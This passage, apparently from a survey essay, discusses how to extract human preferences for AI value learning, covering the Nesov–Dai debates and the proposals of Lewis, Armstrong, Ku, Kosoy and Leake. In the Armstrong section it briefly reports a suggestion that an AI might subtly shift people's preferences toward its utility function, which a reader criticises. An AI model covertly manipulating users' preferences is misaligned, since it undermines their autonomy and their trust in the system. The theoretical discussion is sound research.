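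Opponents can accept that Monday's losses are as bad for her as Saturday's and still deny that anything happens to her on Monday. Some say that she was harmed while she was alive and working on a project that was going to fail. Others deny that there are posthumous harms at all. Frugé thinks it simpler to say that the harm continues as the work unravels, and offers two explanations. Either the person still exists after death as an abstract entity, or a person's wellbeing is something like an artefact, which can outlast its maker.

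Frugé assumes only that Aggie wanted her projects to succeed until she died, even if she wasn't thinking about them. The argument doesn't require her to want anything on Monday. Someone who thinks that the dead no longer have preferences can therefore still hold that others should respect the preferences they had, as people do when they carry out a will.

Under either view, value learning would often rely on what she wanted at the end of her life. But the views can lead to different approaches when circumstances change. Suppose she left money to a charity that later turns out to be a fraud. If her preferences ended with her, an assistant has to apply an old preference to a fact she never knew, and her wish to help people is a better guide than her choice of charity. If she still has preferences in a preserved brain, it might one day be possible to tell her about the fraud and ask what she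 wants done with the money.

Advocates of brain preservation sometimes define death as the point at which the information that makes up a person is irreversibly lost. By that definition, a woman whose brain is well enough preserved isn't dead, and she has preferences in much the same way as a surgical patient whose brain activity has been temporarily stopped. Whether she is dead then depends partly on what technology can ever recover, which nobody knows. The definition also doesn't settle the dispute over her house, because her simulated and restarted selves would still give different answers.

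## What a general theory of preference extraction would have to supply

Every method so far was built for one kind of subject, such as a shopper, a patient or a maze-running network. A general theory would supply a single procedure that takes a complete description of any agent, human or not, and returns its preferences. Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai argued about what such a procedure would involve in online discussions around 2010. They had in mind a highly capable AI that would act on human preferences without checking back with anyone.

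One sceptic asked how anyone would derive a ranking of outcomes from a brain, even with a complete map of it and a perfect simulator to run the map. Nesov admitted he had only vague ideas about how, but the debate clarified much of what an answer would have to do.

Dai asked why people shouldn't just write their preferences down. Nesov thought they were far too detailed for that. Dai agreed that they contain a lot of information, but said a simple goal might still be good enough. For example, someone with the full range of human wants might happily give up everything else they want for a universe full of pleasure, and a machine with that one goal would serve them well. Nesov replied that nobody could know in advance whether a simplified goal was good enough, because checking it would require a more precise account of the person's preferences than anyone has.

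### When the picture of the world changes

Nesov's main reason for distrusting a written list was the ontology problem. People state their preferences in terms of a picture of the world that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose a woman wants her soul to reach heaven, and then concludes that there are no souls. Her original wish doesn't determine whether she would now want to keep her body alive as long as possible, to be remembered, or neither.

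Many changes in how people understand the world leave their preferences intact. People who learned that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen still wanted to drink it. But an AI that discovered new physics could face many cases like that of the soul, where nothing in the new picture clearly corresponds to what the person cared about.

Dai described a case in which even a wish for people to survive becomes unclear. Suppose 100 identical copies of a simulated world and its people are running in step on separate computers, and the operators are short of money. They can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. On average, one copy survives either way, so someone who values each copy equally and is neutral about risk has no reason to favour either option. Someone who only wants these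 people to go on living somewhere should choose the certain copy. Dai preferred that option and guessed that most people would, but few of them have ever needed a view on whether identical copies count separately.

Dai suggested two ways to deal with the ontology problem directly. Researchers could study how people carry their preferences from one picture of the world to another, and program an AI to do the same. Or they could find the correct picture and restate human preferences in its terms. Nesov did not rule out either approach, but thought that nobody yet knew how to start looking for the correct picture.

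### Ranking what to do

Nesov preferred to leave the outside world out of the definition. He treated the agent as a program on an ordinary computer, with a strategy, much like a policy, for responding to inputs. A syntactic preference ranks the strategies the program could follow rather than outcomes in the world. Informally, two agents share a preference if they agree on what should be done in each state of mind.

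The syntactic preference of the woman who wanted to reach heaven covers what she should do and think after she stops believing in souls, so nobody has to translate "soul" into physics beforehand. Nesov recommended that the builders of an AI leave questions about the nature of reality to the AI, which would investigate them in the way the person would want.

Dai objected that some people don't know what they want until they have answered those questions, and asked what the procedure would return in the meantime. Nesov replied that a definition only has to fix a process for reaching the answer. In the same way, "the first prime number with a billion digits" specifies one number, although nobody has worked out what it is.

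Dai also worried that an AI built like this might only simulate the person, who would then start building another AI, and so on. Nesov answered that a person's preference is different from the strategy they actually follow. The AI would look for strategies that rank higher than the person's own, and would find better ones the more it computed.

### A person and a paperclip-maker

Another participant thought that Nesov's test would make everyone's preferences the same. A person who had the entire state of mind of a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible would want that too, and the machine would want what the person wants if it had the person's state of mind. The two therefore seem to agree about what to do in every state.

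Nesov answered that each agent judges the other's situation by its own standards, without taking on the other's mind. The person and the machine disagree about what the machine should do when it is in one of its own states. The participant had suggested a formula that captures this, and Nesov accepted it as an informal explanation. Let J_A(C, s) be what agent A judges that agent C should do in state s. Then A and B share a preference if

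J_A(C, s) = J_B(C, s) for every agent C and every state s

Two invented cases show how the woman at the bakery and the paperclip-maker fail this test.

| Situation | Her judgement | The paperclip-maker's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has a tonne of steel that a hospital needs | Give it to the hospital | Make paperclips |
| She is outside the bakery with money in her pocket | Go home | Buy wire |

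This deals with the objection, but only by relying on J, which is as hard to extract as a preference. A woman who wants cake and an impulsive woman who wants to be healthy can have the same policy. They differ in their judgements about what a person at the bakery door should do, and the definition gives no way to find those judgements in a brain. It is even less clear what J would be for a rat, which presumably has no views on what other agents should do.

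The same participant pointed out that people with a crude picture of the world would be judging the actions of people with an accurate one. Nesov replied that programs have no differences of this sort, because each works only with its own computations. That reply seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. A doctor who has never heard of bacteria can't sensibly judge when a modern surgeon should prescribe antibiotics. The doctor could learn more first, and Nesov did describe preference as what someone would want after unlimited reflection, but then the definition has the same difficulties as idealised preferences.

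Nesov also expected that no general method could decide whether two agents share a preference, just as no general method can decide whether two programs always give the same output. People can still settle special cases, such as two exact copies of one program.

### Telling preferences from faults

A program's behaviour depends on its preferences, but also on its limited memory, its shortcuts and its hardware faults. Dai asked how Nesov would distinguish the preferences from these other influences. Nesov answered that human preferences are largely about the world, and that the AI's hardware is part of the world. An AI with human preferences would therefore want to protect its hardware from faults and replace it when something better became available.

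This explains how an AI might look after the right preferences once it had them, but Nesov acknowledged that he had not described how to separate a person's preferences from her faults. He thought that a strategy alone was probably not enough and that the procedure would have to examine how the person works inside. He suspected that two agents with different preferences could behave identically in every situation, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's later theorem.

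One participant proposed working backwards from machines whose utility functions are known. In principle, engineers know how to build a machine that pursues a given utility function, so they could list every such machine and look for one that matches the person. But a person would match only if she were already an ideal agent of that design. When the participant added flawed machines to the list, too many matched. The woman at the bakery matches a sound machine for getting cake, but she also matches a machine for staying healthy that malfunctions near bakeries. The participant accepted that the method would need a theory of which machine is more flawed.

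Beliefs cause similar trouble. If an agent has a separate part that makes predictions, an observer could replace those predictions with the truth and see what the agent then pursues. A critic objected that most human goals have beliefs built into them, so removing the beliefs would leave only drives such as hunger. For example, people grieve for a friend because of shared memories and hopes, and the friend's identical twin, with the same drives, would be no replacement.

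The critic's argument is strongest against replacing every belief, but Sam can learn that the green paste is wasabi and keep all his memories and hopes. Still, somebody would have to decide which beliefs to replace, and a person whose whole life rests on a delusion might have no clear preferences without it.

Nesov thought it was a mistake to look for the division between beliefs and desires in the person. A car has no single "strength", but engineers with a full description of the car can calculate what would happen to it in a crash. Similarly, even if a person's brain had no separate parts for beliefs and desires, a fairly simple rule might turn a complete description of the person into a wiser version of her, though nobody in the discussion had such a rule.

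### Finding the agent

A physical description of the world contains no labels for preferences, and some people in the discussions concluded, as Armstrong later did, that preferences are always an interpretation. Others thought simple cases were clear enough. For example, a room with a thermostat returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, whereas without one its temperature follows the weather. An observer could therefore look for agents by comparing what happens with and without a system, and checking whether the difference looks like progress towards some goal.

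The comparison depends on where the observer draws the boundary. If the boundary contains only the thermostat and boiler, the system aims for 20 degrees. If it also contains the owner, who turns the dial down whenever she goes out, the system seems to aim for comfort at low cost. The observer also has to decide what "without the system" means, since removing a thermostat and jamming it in the "on" position have different effects.

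These choices may not matter much in practice. Predictions about the physical world also rest on assumptions that nobody can prove, and people still agree about where a dropped stone will land. But a person's boundaries are less definite than a stone's. Nesov wanted a rigid boundary around the mind because his definition needs clear inputs and outputs, but he conceded that a brain doesn't provide one. People do some of their thinking outside their heads, for instance in notebooks, and tiny physical events inside the brain can affect a thought without being part of it.

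### Conflicts, gaps and changes of mind

Another critic doubted that anyone has a precise ranking for a procedure to find. People make circular choices, refuse to reach good outcomes by unethical means, and seek out experiences that will change what they want. The critic did not want people to die, for example, but would not keep someone alive against their will.

Nesov answered that a preference can include such conditions. That is a good reply about the person who chooses to die, because "people live unless they choose not to" is a definite preference. It is less convincing about preferences that change over time. Nesov regarded such drift as a defect that agents would want to correct, but the critic replied that he did not want to correct it. A procedure that returned one fixed ranking for him would get at least that preference wrong.

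### How would anyone check?

Dai asked how anyone would know that the procedure's answer was right and that a subtle bug had not corrupted it. Nesov expected the result to be a system that would act on the preferences, not a list that people could read through, so people would have to understand the method itself. They should probably do this on simple examples, because it might be too late to correct anything by the time they applied the method to the incomprehensible detail of a human brain.

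Dai asked whether the examples would be as simple as a hydrogen atom, a DNA molecule or a microbe. Nesov had no definite answer but suggested something in a closed world, such as a computer simulation with no outside contact, though he recognised that his approach was meant to work without this restriction. An agent whose world is fully known from the start never has to revise its picture of that world, so success there would be no evidence that the method solves the ontology problem. Designers could improve the test by giving a simulated agent a false theory of its world and letting it discover the truth.

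Even people who know everything about an agent may disagree about what it prefers. Dai's test case is an agent with two parts. The hidden part wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act, but it controls the conscious part through pleasure and pain and by changing the conscious part's interests. The conscious part chooses all the actions and knows nothing about the hidden part. It may sincerely love mathematics for years, then suddenly find it pointless and go into politics because the hidden part has found a better route to status.

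Dai considered three answers to the question of what this agent prefers:

- The hidden part's goals are the real ones, and the love of mathematics is only a means to them.
- Only the conscious part counts, perhaps because only conscious beings matter morally. The result then depends on whether the extraction happens before or after the change of career.
- The two parts are like separate individuals, and the agent's preferences are a compromise between them.

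Dai specified exactly how this agent works, yet people can still disagree about what it wants. Most people agree on what a thermostat wants, but it has no inner conflict on which to test a method. Researchers therefore need cases in between, possibly including Sam's wasabi, that are complicated enough to include errors and conflicts but clear enough for people to agree on the answer.

### Seven requirements

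These arguments suggest that a general theory would have to do the following:

1. Find the agent in a physical description. Otherwise the procedure can't start until a person has pointed out whose preferences to look for.
2. Draw the agent's boundary. The same machinery can seem to have different goals depending on how much of its surroundings the observer includes.
3. Separate beliefs, preferences and errors. An assistant that can't do this will repeat people's mistakes or "correct" things they care about.
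4. Carry preferences across changes in the picture of the world. A capable AI will learn things that the person never imagined, and must still know what counts as success.
5. Handle conflicts and gaps. People want incompatible things and have no view on many questions, so a method that always returns a complete ranking will invent some of it.
6. Work when the agent is not running. The patients who most need a substitute decision can't respond to anything.
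7. Give results that people can check on cases with known answers. A wrong ranking might look just as plausible as the right one.

Nesov's approach works well for agents that aren't running, because it starts from a program's code, which is the same whether or not the computer is on. It is weakest at separating preferences from errors.

Many uses need only some of the seven items on the list. For example, a doctor deciding about a ventilator knows who the patient is and can describe the options in terms the patient would have understood. An AI that had to act for people in circumstances nobody foresaw would need all seven.

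### Reasons instead of rankings

Some researchers think that preferences are the wrong thing to extract. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object, much as Spizzirri does, that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, addictions, fads and social pressure. Like de Font-Reaulx, they also object that it leaves out the reasons people have for their values, such as that honesty makes trust possible. When two groups disagree about free speech, their rankings make the dispute look like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer.

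Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values support one another. One existing method uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks people what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it is compassionate. The method records the considerations they value as more than a means to an end, rather than slogans like "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

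*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the research literature. Of the 94 papers it reviews on aligning AI with human values, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in. Only 3 per cent had a thick account of values, meaning one that describes them in their social setting. The heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising, because the papers were found by following citations of four influential works, most of them about training models on human feedback.

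The complaint about impulses and addictions is right about preferences understood as patterns in choices, but it has less force against preferences in the sense used here, because a person's ranking of outcomes needn't include her impulses. Edelman and colleagues anticipate this reply. They note that economists who try to "launder" preferences, by removing the effects of addiction or misinformation, have to bring in outside judgements about what to remove. That is true, and Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about normative assumptions. But a thick model also needs such judgements, since someone has to decide what counts as a value, though it has the advantage of making them explicit.

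A sufficiently detailed ranking also partly reveals a person's reasons. If a woman values honesty only because it makes trust possible, she will be indifferent to it when it doesn't affect trust. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking detailed enough to capture this would be impractically large. This is a strong practical argument for recording reasons, which also help with the ontology problem. If the woman who wanted to reach heaven mainly hoped to see her dead parents again, an assistant that knew this could better judge what she would want after losing her faith than if it knew only that she wanted to reach heaven.

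However, an observer still has to infer thick values, and a richer model of values means inferring more from the same evidence. Interview answers are behaviour too, and the experiment with swapped photographs showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. The interviewer may also have suggested the values that people report.

Checking the result may be harder too. Smart and colleagues' annotators agreed 88.8 per cent of the time about whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 52.8 per cent of the time about whether its account of values was thin or thick. This is only indirect evidence, because they were classifying papers rather than people's values, but it suggests that even specialists don't yet share a clear idea of what a thick account looks like.

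At the bakery, a thick model could help by excluding some explanations. If the woman buys cake only because her colleagues do, the interview might reveal this, and an assistant could discount that motive. But she might say that she attends to comfort and pleasure when she buys cake, and to her health when she walks past. People value all of these for their own sake, so the model would exclude none of them. Edelman and colleagues mention that such values can be reconciled by finding a broader value that explains when each should take priority, as respect for other people might do for honesty and tact. The woman's broader value might be looking after herself. She would have to accept that she had cared about this all along, and an observer would have to judge whether she had discovered it or had only agreed to a suggestion.

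## Proposed theories of preference extraction

At least five published proposals describe how to infer a person's preferences from facts about them. Some are close to computer programs, and others are closer to philosophical theories. Nobody has fully applied any of them to a human, so the case for and against them rests on arguments and small worked examples.

### Lewis: making sense of Karl

The oldest proposal comes from outside AI. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his body moves, what happens in his brain and how he would behave in other circumstances. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis was less interested in how a real investigator would do this than in how the physical facts determine the answer.

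Leaving out the parts about language, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Consider every possible combination of beliefs and desires that Karl might have.
2. Favour combinations that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Lewis called this the rationalisation principle.
3. Favour combinations in which Karl believes what we would believe if we had his evidence, and desires what we would desire if we had lived his life. This is the principle of charity.

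The example of Sam eating a spoonful of wasabi shows why both principles are necessary. Sam may like avocado and think the paste is avocado, or may know it is wasabi and enjoy the pain. Either combination of belief and preference would give Sam a reason to eat it. The principle of charity supports the first, because the paste looks like avocado and hardly anyone enjoys a spoonful of wasabi.

The principles can also conflict. At the bakery door, rationalisation suggests that the woman wants cake, while charity may suggest that she wants to be healthy, as most people do. Lewis gave no formula for weighing one principle against the other.

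The main objection is that too many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour. Lewis raised a version of it in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). One can distort the beliefs and desires in a sensible combination so that the distortions cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. Alice's call in the poker game has this structure. Lewis's solution was to favour natural contents over contrived ones. For example, we should interpret someone as wanting a long life, and not as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

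Lewis wrote in 1974 that if someone proved his principles allowed two perfect but really different solutions, he would conclude that some principles were still missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore wouldn't have worried him much, since it covers only behaviour and simplicity. But if every failure just shows that a principle is missing, no failure can count against the theory.

Charity is a normative assumption that uses the interpreter's own values as the standard. It works best for people who resemble the interpreter and tends to make unusual people seem more ordinary than they are. Armstrong's alien applied something like charity when she assumed that humans are sincere in public because her own species is.

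Karl's death would not be an obstacle, because the physical facts include his past. Philosophers still develop and criticise the theory, but it has never been precise enough to run as a program.

### Armstrong: combining partial preferences

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for constructing a utility function for one person at one time. It starts from partial preferences, the judgements within small mental models described earlier. Each partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, and has a weight representing its strength.

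The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the person's partial preferences, including the ones that one-step hypotheticals would bring to mind.
2. Work out what the symbols in them refer to. If some variable in the brain reliably tracks how much money people have, for instance, it may stand for "rich".
3. Group similar preferences and extend each group to all situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
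4. Combine the results into one utility function, using the weights.
5. Use the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, to adjust the weights, and then combine everything again.

The main normative assumption is that preferences consist of these labels of "better" and "worse" in mental models. Armstrong acknowledges that nothing in the universe forces anyone to choose this assumption. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the definition concerns what happens inside the brain.

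*Toy model piece 5* explains the combining rule. Suppose that preference i has weight wᵢ and ranks outcome H above outcome G, and let Ûᵢ be the same preference on a standard scale. The best overall utility function U is the one that minimises

Σ wᵢ × average of [ wᵢ(Ûᵢ(H) − Ûᵢ(G)) − (U(H) − U(G)) ]²

The sum covers all the partial preferences, and each average covers all the pairs that the preference ranks. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* treats each preference as specifying how far apart two outcomes should be, then finds the utility function that departs least from these distances overall. Giving a preference more weight increases the distance it specifies and also makes departures from that distance count for more.

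Suppose the woman at the bakery has two conflicting partial preferences. Thinking about pleasure, she ranks cake above going home with a weight of 4. Thinking about health, she ranks going home above cake with a weight of 6. Let d be the value of going home minus the value of cake. The rule minimises

4(−4 − d)² + 6(6 − d)²

The minimum is at d = 2, so she should go home. With only two outcomes, the answer is the difference between the weights.

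A third option can be a compromise. Suppose the bakery also sells pears, which are nearly as pleasant as cake and nearly as healthy as eating nothing. The middle columns show each preference multiplied by its weight.

| Outcome | Pleasure (weight 4) | Health (weight 6) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Pear | 3 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Go home | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |

Here the combined value is a weighted average of the two columns, with 60% of the weight on health and 40% on pleasure, so an assistant should buy her a pear. Armstrong expects most conflicts to allow such compromises, because people's preferences are rarely complete opposites.

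Now suppose she also has a meta-preference for caring less about pleasure, which halves the weight of pleasure to 2. The combined values become 0.5 for cake, 4.1 for a pear and 4.5 for going home, so the assistant should now take her straight home.

Armstrong had earlier proposed adding the preferences up, but this counts some of them twice. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, each with a weight of 1. This already implies a preference for A over C, but under addition, a direct preference for A over C would widen the gap between them further. Under the new rule, the gap is 2 without the direct preference and 4/3 with it, because a direct preference with a weight of 1 is evidence of a smaller gap.

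The rule also produces a complete ranking when the person doesn't have one. If no partial preference connects two groups of outcomes, the rule gives both groups the same average value. Armstrong tried the rule on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. The robot had never compared a blue egg on the belt with one elsewhere, and the rule assigned a positive value to some positions of eggs on the belt that should have had none. Armstrong called these values odd and gave the robot a meta-preference that removed them, but a person might not have a suitable meta-preference.

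Charlie Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features that made sense to them, then got better results from large models with far fewer hand-designed ones. Steiner suspects that the same will happen in value learning. He also distrusts meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles about their own reasoning that would be disastrous if anyone applied them.

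The agenda includes some protection against bad principles. Meta-preferences can only adjust weights, each can refer only to those below it, and the process always starts from a fixed method. Armstrong also gives little or no role to meta-preferences such as "if a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it", since anyone could use them to argue the person into almost anything. These rules prevent loops and some kinds of manipulation, but they don't show that the final weights are good.

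Other critics focused on the earlier steps. One wanted positive conscious experiences to exist but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said that the problem belonged to the step that interprets symbols. Another critic pointed out that a woman who imagines her brother's point of view has a model of him in her head, including his likes and dislikes, and an observer would have to know that these are his and not hers. This critic thought that neuroscience was more than ten years away from reading such models, but was nevertheless more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

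Armstrong expects almost everyone to disagree when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving people in constructing the utility function. He also suggests that, if the function is clearly safe, the AI might subtly shift people's preferences towards it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the agenda's efforts elsewhere to stop an AI from influencing the preferences it is learning.

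To apply the procedure to a person whose brain has stopped, someone would have to simulate her reactions or infer them from the structure of her brain. A map of the brain alone would not be enough, because most partial preferences are ones she would form if prompted.

By 2022 Armstrong was working on a narrower problem at Aligned AI. In an interview for Filan's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described how to extend a concept when the model of the world it was based on breaks down. Suppose an AI learns from pictures where every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". If it is then shown a smiling face labelled "sad", it should detect that its old goal has at least two possible meanings and generate both. This addresses the ontology problem, which the original agenda mostly left open. Armstrong said that there is no true essence of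 human value to find, and that experiments would have to show how well extrapolation works. Nobody has yet carried out the full 2019 procedure on a person.

### Ku: a decision algorithm for a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI resembles Lewis's theory but is written as computer code. Ku introduced it in 2019 in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The theory assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. A causal model specifies how each state leads to the next and what would happen if somebody changed part of a state.

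For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm, which is a description in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. The description has to match how the brain changes at every step. If we let the woman's brain run for a moment and then translate its new state into beliefs and preferences, we should get the same result as if we had translated the old state first and then run the decision algorithm for one step. This excludes many arbitrary labels, because a part of the brain labelled "wants cake" has to behave like a desire for cake whatever the brain sees or hears.

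More than one algorithm may pass, so Ku adds further criteria. The best algorithm compresses the brain's workings into a short description, has coherent probabilities, chooses actions that suit its goals, and explains as much of the brain as possible. Together, these criteria exclude the degenerate explanations from the impossibility theorem, at least in their simplest forms. An algorithm with no preferences explains too little, and one that always picks the worst action doesn't act to suit its goals. A long list of everything the woman does, with a reward for each item, would be a poor compression.

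The last stage idealises the result. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program simulates every possible future from the person's present state and combines the preferences she would end up with. A future counts for more if it is likely, if she remains recognisably herself, and if her values change in ways that meet her own higher-order standards for what to value and how to decide. For example, a future in which she reviews her eating habits and decides to trust her choices at noon would count for much more than one in which a head injury changes her tastes. The same kind of calculation then combines different people's preferences.

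One reader asked how the program would recognise a distortion, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that the person's own higher-order standards don't govern. This definition works well if the woman believes that the smell of cake shouldn't decide what she eats. It gives no clear answer if she has never thought about it, or if she has one standard that favours self-control and another that favours spontaneity.

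*25 min talk on MetaEthical.AI with questions from Stuart* (2021) drew a more basic objection. Ku chooses the description in terms of beliefs and desires because it explains the brain best, but a critic asked who it is best for, since an observer who could track every particle would predict the woman's behaviour perfectly without mentioning desires. The critic also pointed out that the same thermostat could be wired to a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody could tell what it was for by looking only inside it.

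Ku replied that desires are real if physical states play the right role, even if a physical description could leave them out. Ku thinks the simplest systems, such as a thermostat, refer only to their own sensory states. A more complex mind can refer to things outside itself because it reasons about what causes its sensations. This is a reasonable reply to the thermostat example, but the criteria for a good explanation are still normative assumptions that come from Ku rather than from the brain. The rules for weighting possible futures and for combining different people's preferences are also normative assumptions.

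Another reader doubted that anyone could compute functions such as "map each brain to its rational self's values". Ku answered that only one component, Kolmogorov complexity, is strictly uncomputable, and that an approximation could replace it. The rest is computable in principle but would take an astronomically long time. At that point about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had an automated test.

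The first version also took the correct picture of the world as given, so it didn't solve the ontology problem. It ranked outcomes without capturing how the person felt about risk, such as whether she would prefer a middling outcome to an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku accepted that this needed fixing.

Applying the program to a preserved brain would require a causal model of how the brain used to work, because the program depends on how the brain would respond to every possible input, and a preserved brain no longer responds to any. Ku describes the theory as developed and programmed, with some details still to work out, and the 2021 talk seems to be its most recent full presentation. The code is a precise statement of the theory, but no existing computer could run it on a brain.

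### Kosoy: scoring goals by how well a policy serves them

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal also covers how to find the person, a step that Lewis, Armstrong and Ku take for granted. She first called it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and later renamed it physicalist superimitation. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) explains it without most of the mathematics.

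It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when one can't assign a precise probability to everything. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* defines a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, that takes a hypothesis about the universe and determines which computations that universe runs. The basic idea is to compare what the world would be like if a program had different outputs. If a robot would move left when program P outputs 0 and right when P outputs 1, then something in that world is running P.

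The AI then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the programs running in the universe that behave like agents.
2. Pick out the precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. The engineer who switched it on is one, but so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable.
3. Decide which precursor is the user, for instance by requiring a very direct influence on the AI and a rough match with a model of human thinking.
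4. Infer the user's utility function from what the user did before the AI existed, and maximise it.

Using only the past means the AI gains nothing by changing what the user wants. There is also no approval or reward channel for it to tamper with.

Let G be the program that the user's mind runs and G* the policy it actually follows. The score of a utility function U is

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ]

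K(U) is the complexity of U in bits, so each extra bit halves the score. U(⌈G⌉, π) is how well things would go according to U if the program followed policy π instead of its own. The denominator is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a fixed distribution would do at least as well as the real one. A utility function therefore scores highly if it is simple and a random policy is unlikely to score as well on it as the person's own policy does.

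Ten decisions at the bakery, each to buy cake or walk past, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. Suppose that all of them are equally likely, that the first three utility functions below are equally simple, and that the last needs ten extra bits to list what she did each evening.

| Utility function | Policies at least as good as hers | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is equally good | 1,024 | 1 |
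| The more cake, the better | 176 | 5.8 |
| The less cake, the better | 968 | 1.1 |
| Only her exact sequence of choices is good | 1 | 1 |

The formula favours the explanation that the person wants cake. Its main normative assumption, that people are better than chance at getting what they want, breaks the tie between a preference and its opposite. A utility function that rewards the person's exact choices fits perfectly, but its complexity cancels out that advantage.

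If she wants to be healthy and is impulsive, the formula has inferred the wrong preference. More decisions could correct this. If we add ten decisions at noon, when she always declines cake, she buys cake seven times in 20. The score for "the less cake, the better" then rises to 7.6, and the score for "the more cake, the better" falls to about 1.1. But the result depends on how many decisions of each kind we include, and the formula treats her choices at noon as no more reliable as evidence of what she wants than her choices at the door.

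A reader of another summary of the proposal found a further difficulty. If a person makes enough decisions, the best explanation may be a utility function that rewards behaving exactly as their brain does. Each extra decision halves the chance that a random policy would match the person's decisions, while the length of the program that describes the brain stays the same. Suppose this function is 1,000 bits longer than "the more cake, the better", and the woman keeps buying cake 70 per cent of the time. It would become the better explanation after about 1,140 evenings. An AI that adopted it would help her do exactly what she already does, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner.

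The difficulty depends on drawing random policies uniformly. If we instead draw them from a distribution that favours short programs, a policy that takes K bits to describe has a probability of roughly 2^(−K). The copying function then gains about K bits from its fit and loses about K bits for its complexity, so it has little advantage. The choice of distribution is therefore another assumption that affects what the AI concludes a person wants.

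Soto makes a different criticism in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. The AI would act on the preferences a few people had at one time, which would permanently affect the future even if those people wanted later generations to decide for themselves. According to Soto, Kosoy thinks some locking-in of values is inevitable, so the aim should be to understand agency and preferences well enough to choose the best kind of lock-in. She is pessimistic about plans that leave such decisions to future humanity.

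Kosoy herself thinks the strongest objection is that, in the underlying theory, an agent can never prefer that fewer computations run, other things being equal. But people do have such preferences. For example, someone who wants a mind in agony not to exist wants a certain computation not to run. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of meant accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

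The AI could also come to believe that it lives in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence it, since such a world might have a simpler description than ours. It might then choose the wrong user. Kosoy hopes that a good enough test for who counts as a human user would prevent this.

The scoring formula could apply to someone who has died or whose brain has stopped, because it needs only the policy that the person's program followed while it was running. But the full protocol would probably choose someone else to serve, since it looks for a user with a close causal connection to the AI. Kosoy has said that inferring utility functions needs a lot more research before it is fully specified. The proposal is still theoretical and would require an advanced AI with a very specific design.

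### Leake: asking a simulated person

Tamsin Leake's QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, sets out the reasons for the plan and its mathematics. Instead of inferring preferences from a brain or from behaviour, the plan defines the AI's goal as whatever a particular person would write down in answer to a question:

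1. A woman spends a fixed period, such as a day, at a computer. At the start it stores a long block of random data, called the question. At the end she stores another block, called the answer.
2. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe and looks for the two blocks in each. The first is so long and random that it is very unlikely to occur anywhere else.
3. For each hypothesis, the AI works out what the answer would have been if the first block had contained a real question.
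4. The question asks her to specify what the AI should do, in a form that a computer can evaluate.

If she needs more than a day, her answer can include notes and a request to pass them to another version of herself, who starts the same day again with the notes as her question. A chain of 1,000 such days would give her almost three years of working time, though no version of her would live through more than one day.

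Nobody has to actually run those days. The definition fixes the goal before anyone calculates it, as with Nesov's billion-digit prime, and the AI acts on its best estimate until it can calculate more.

The plan leaves it to the person to separate her preferences from her mistakes. If she isn't sure whether her love of cake is a preference or a weakness, she can think about it, read psychology or leave it to a later version of herself. She can deal with the ontology problem the same way, by studying physics before she answers. The main normative assumption is that whatever she writes counts as correct. The definition contains no other standard by which her answer could be wrong, even if she misunderstands the question or makes a mistake in her code.

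Ku's criticism of a similar proposal that Christiano made in 2012 also applies here. A simulation of a whole person includes her biases. The simulated person might become wiser, but she might also keep her moral blind spots, lose touch with reality in such strange circumstances, or gradually develop different values.

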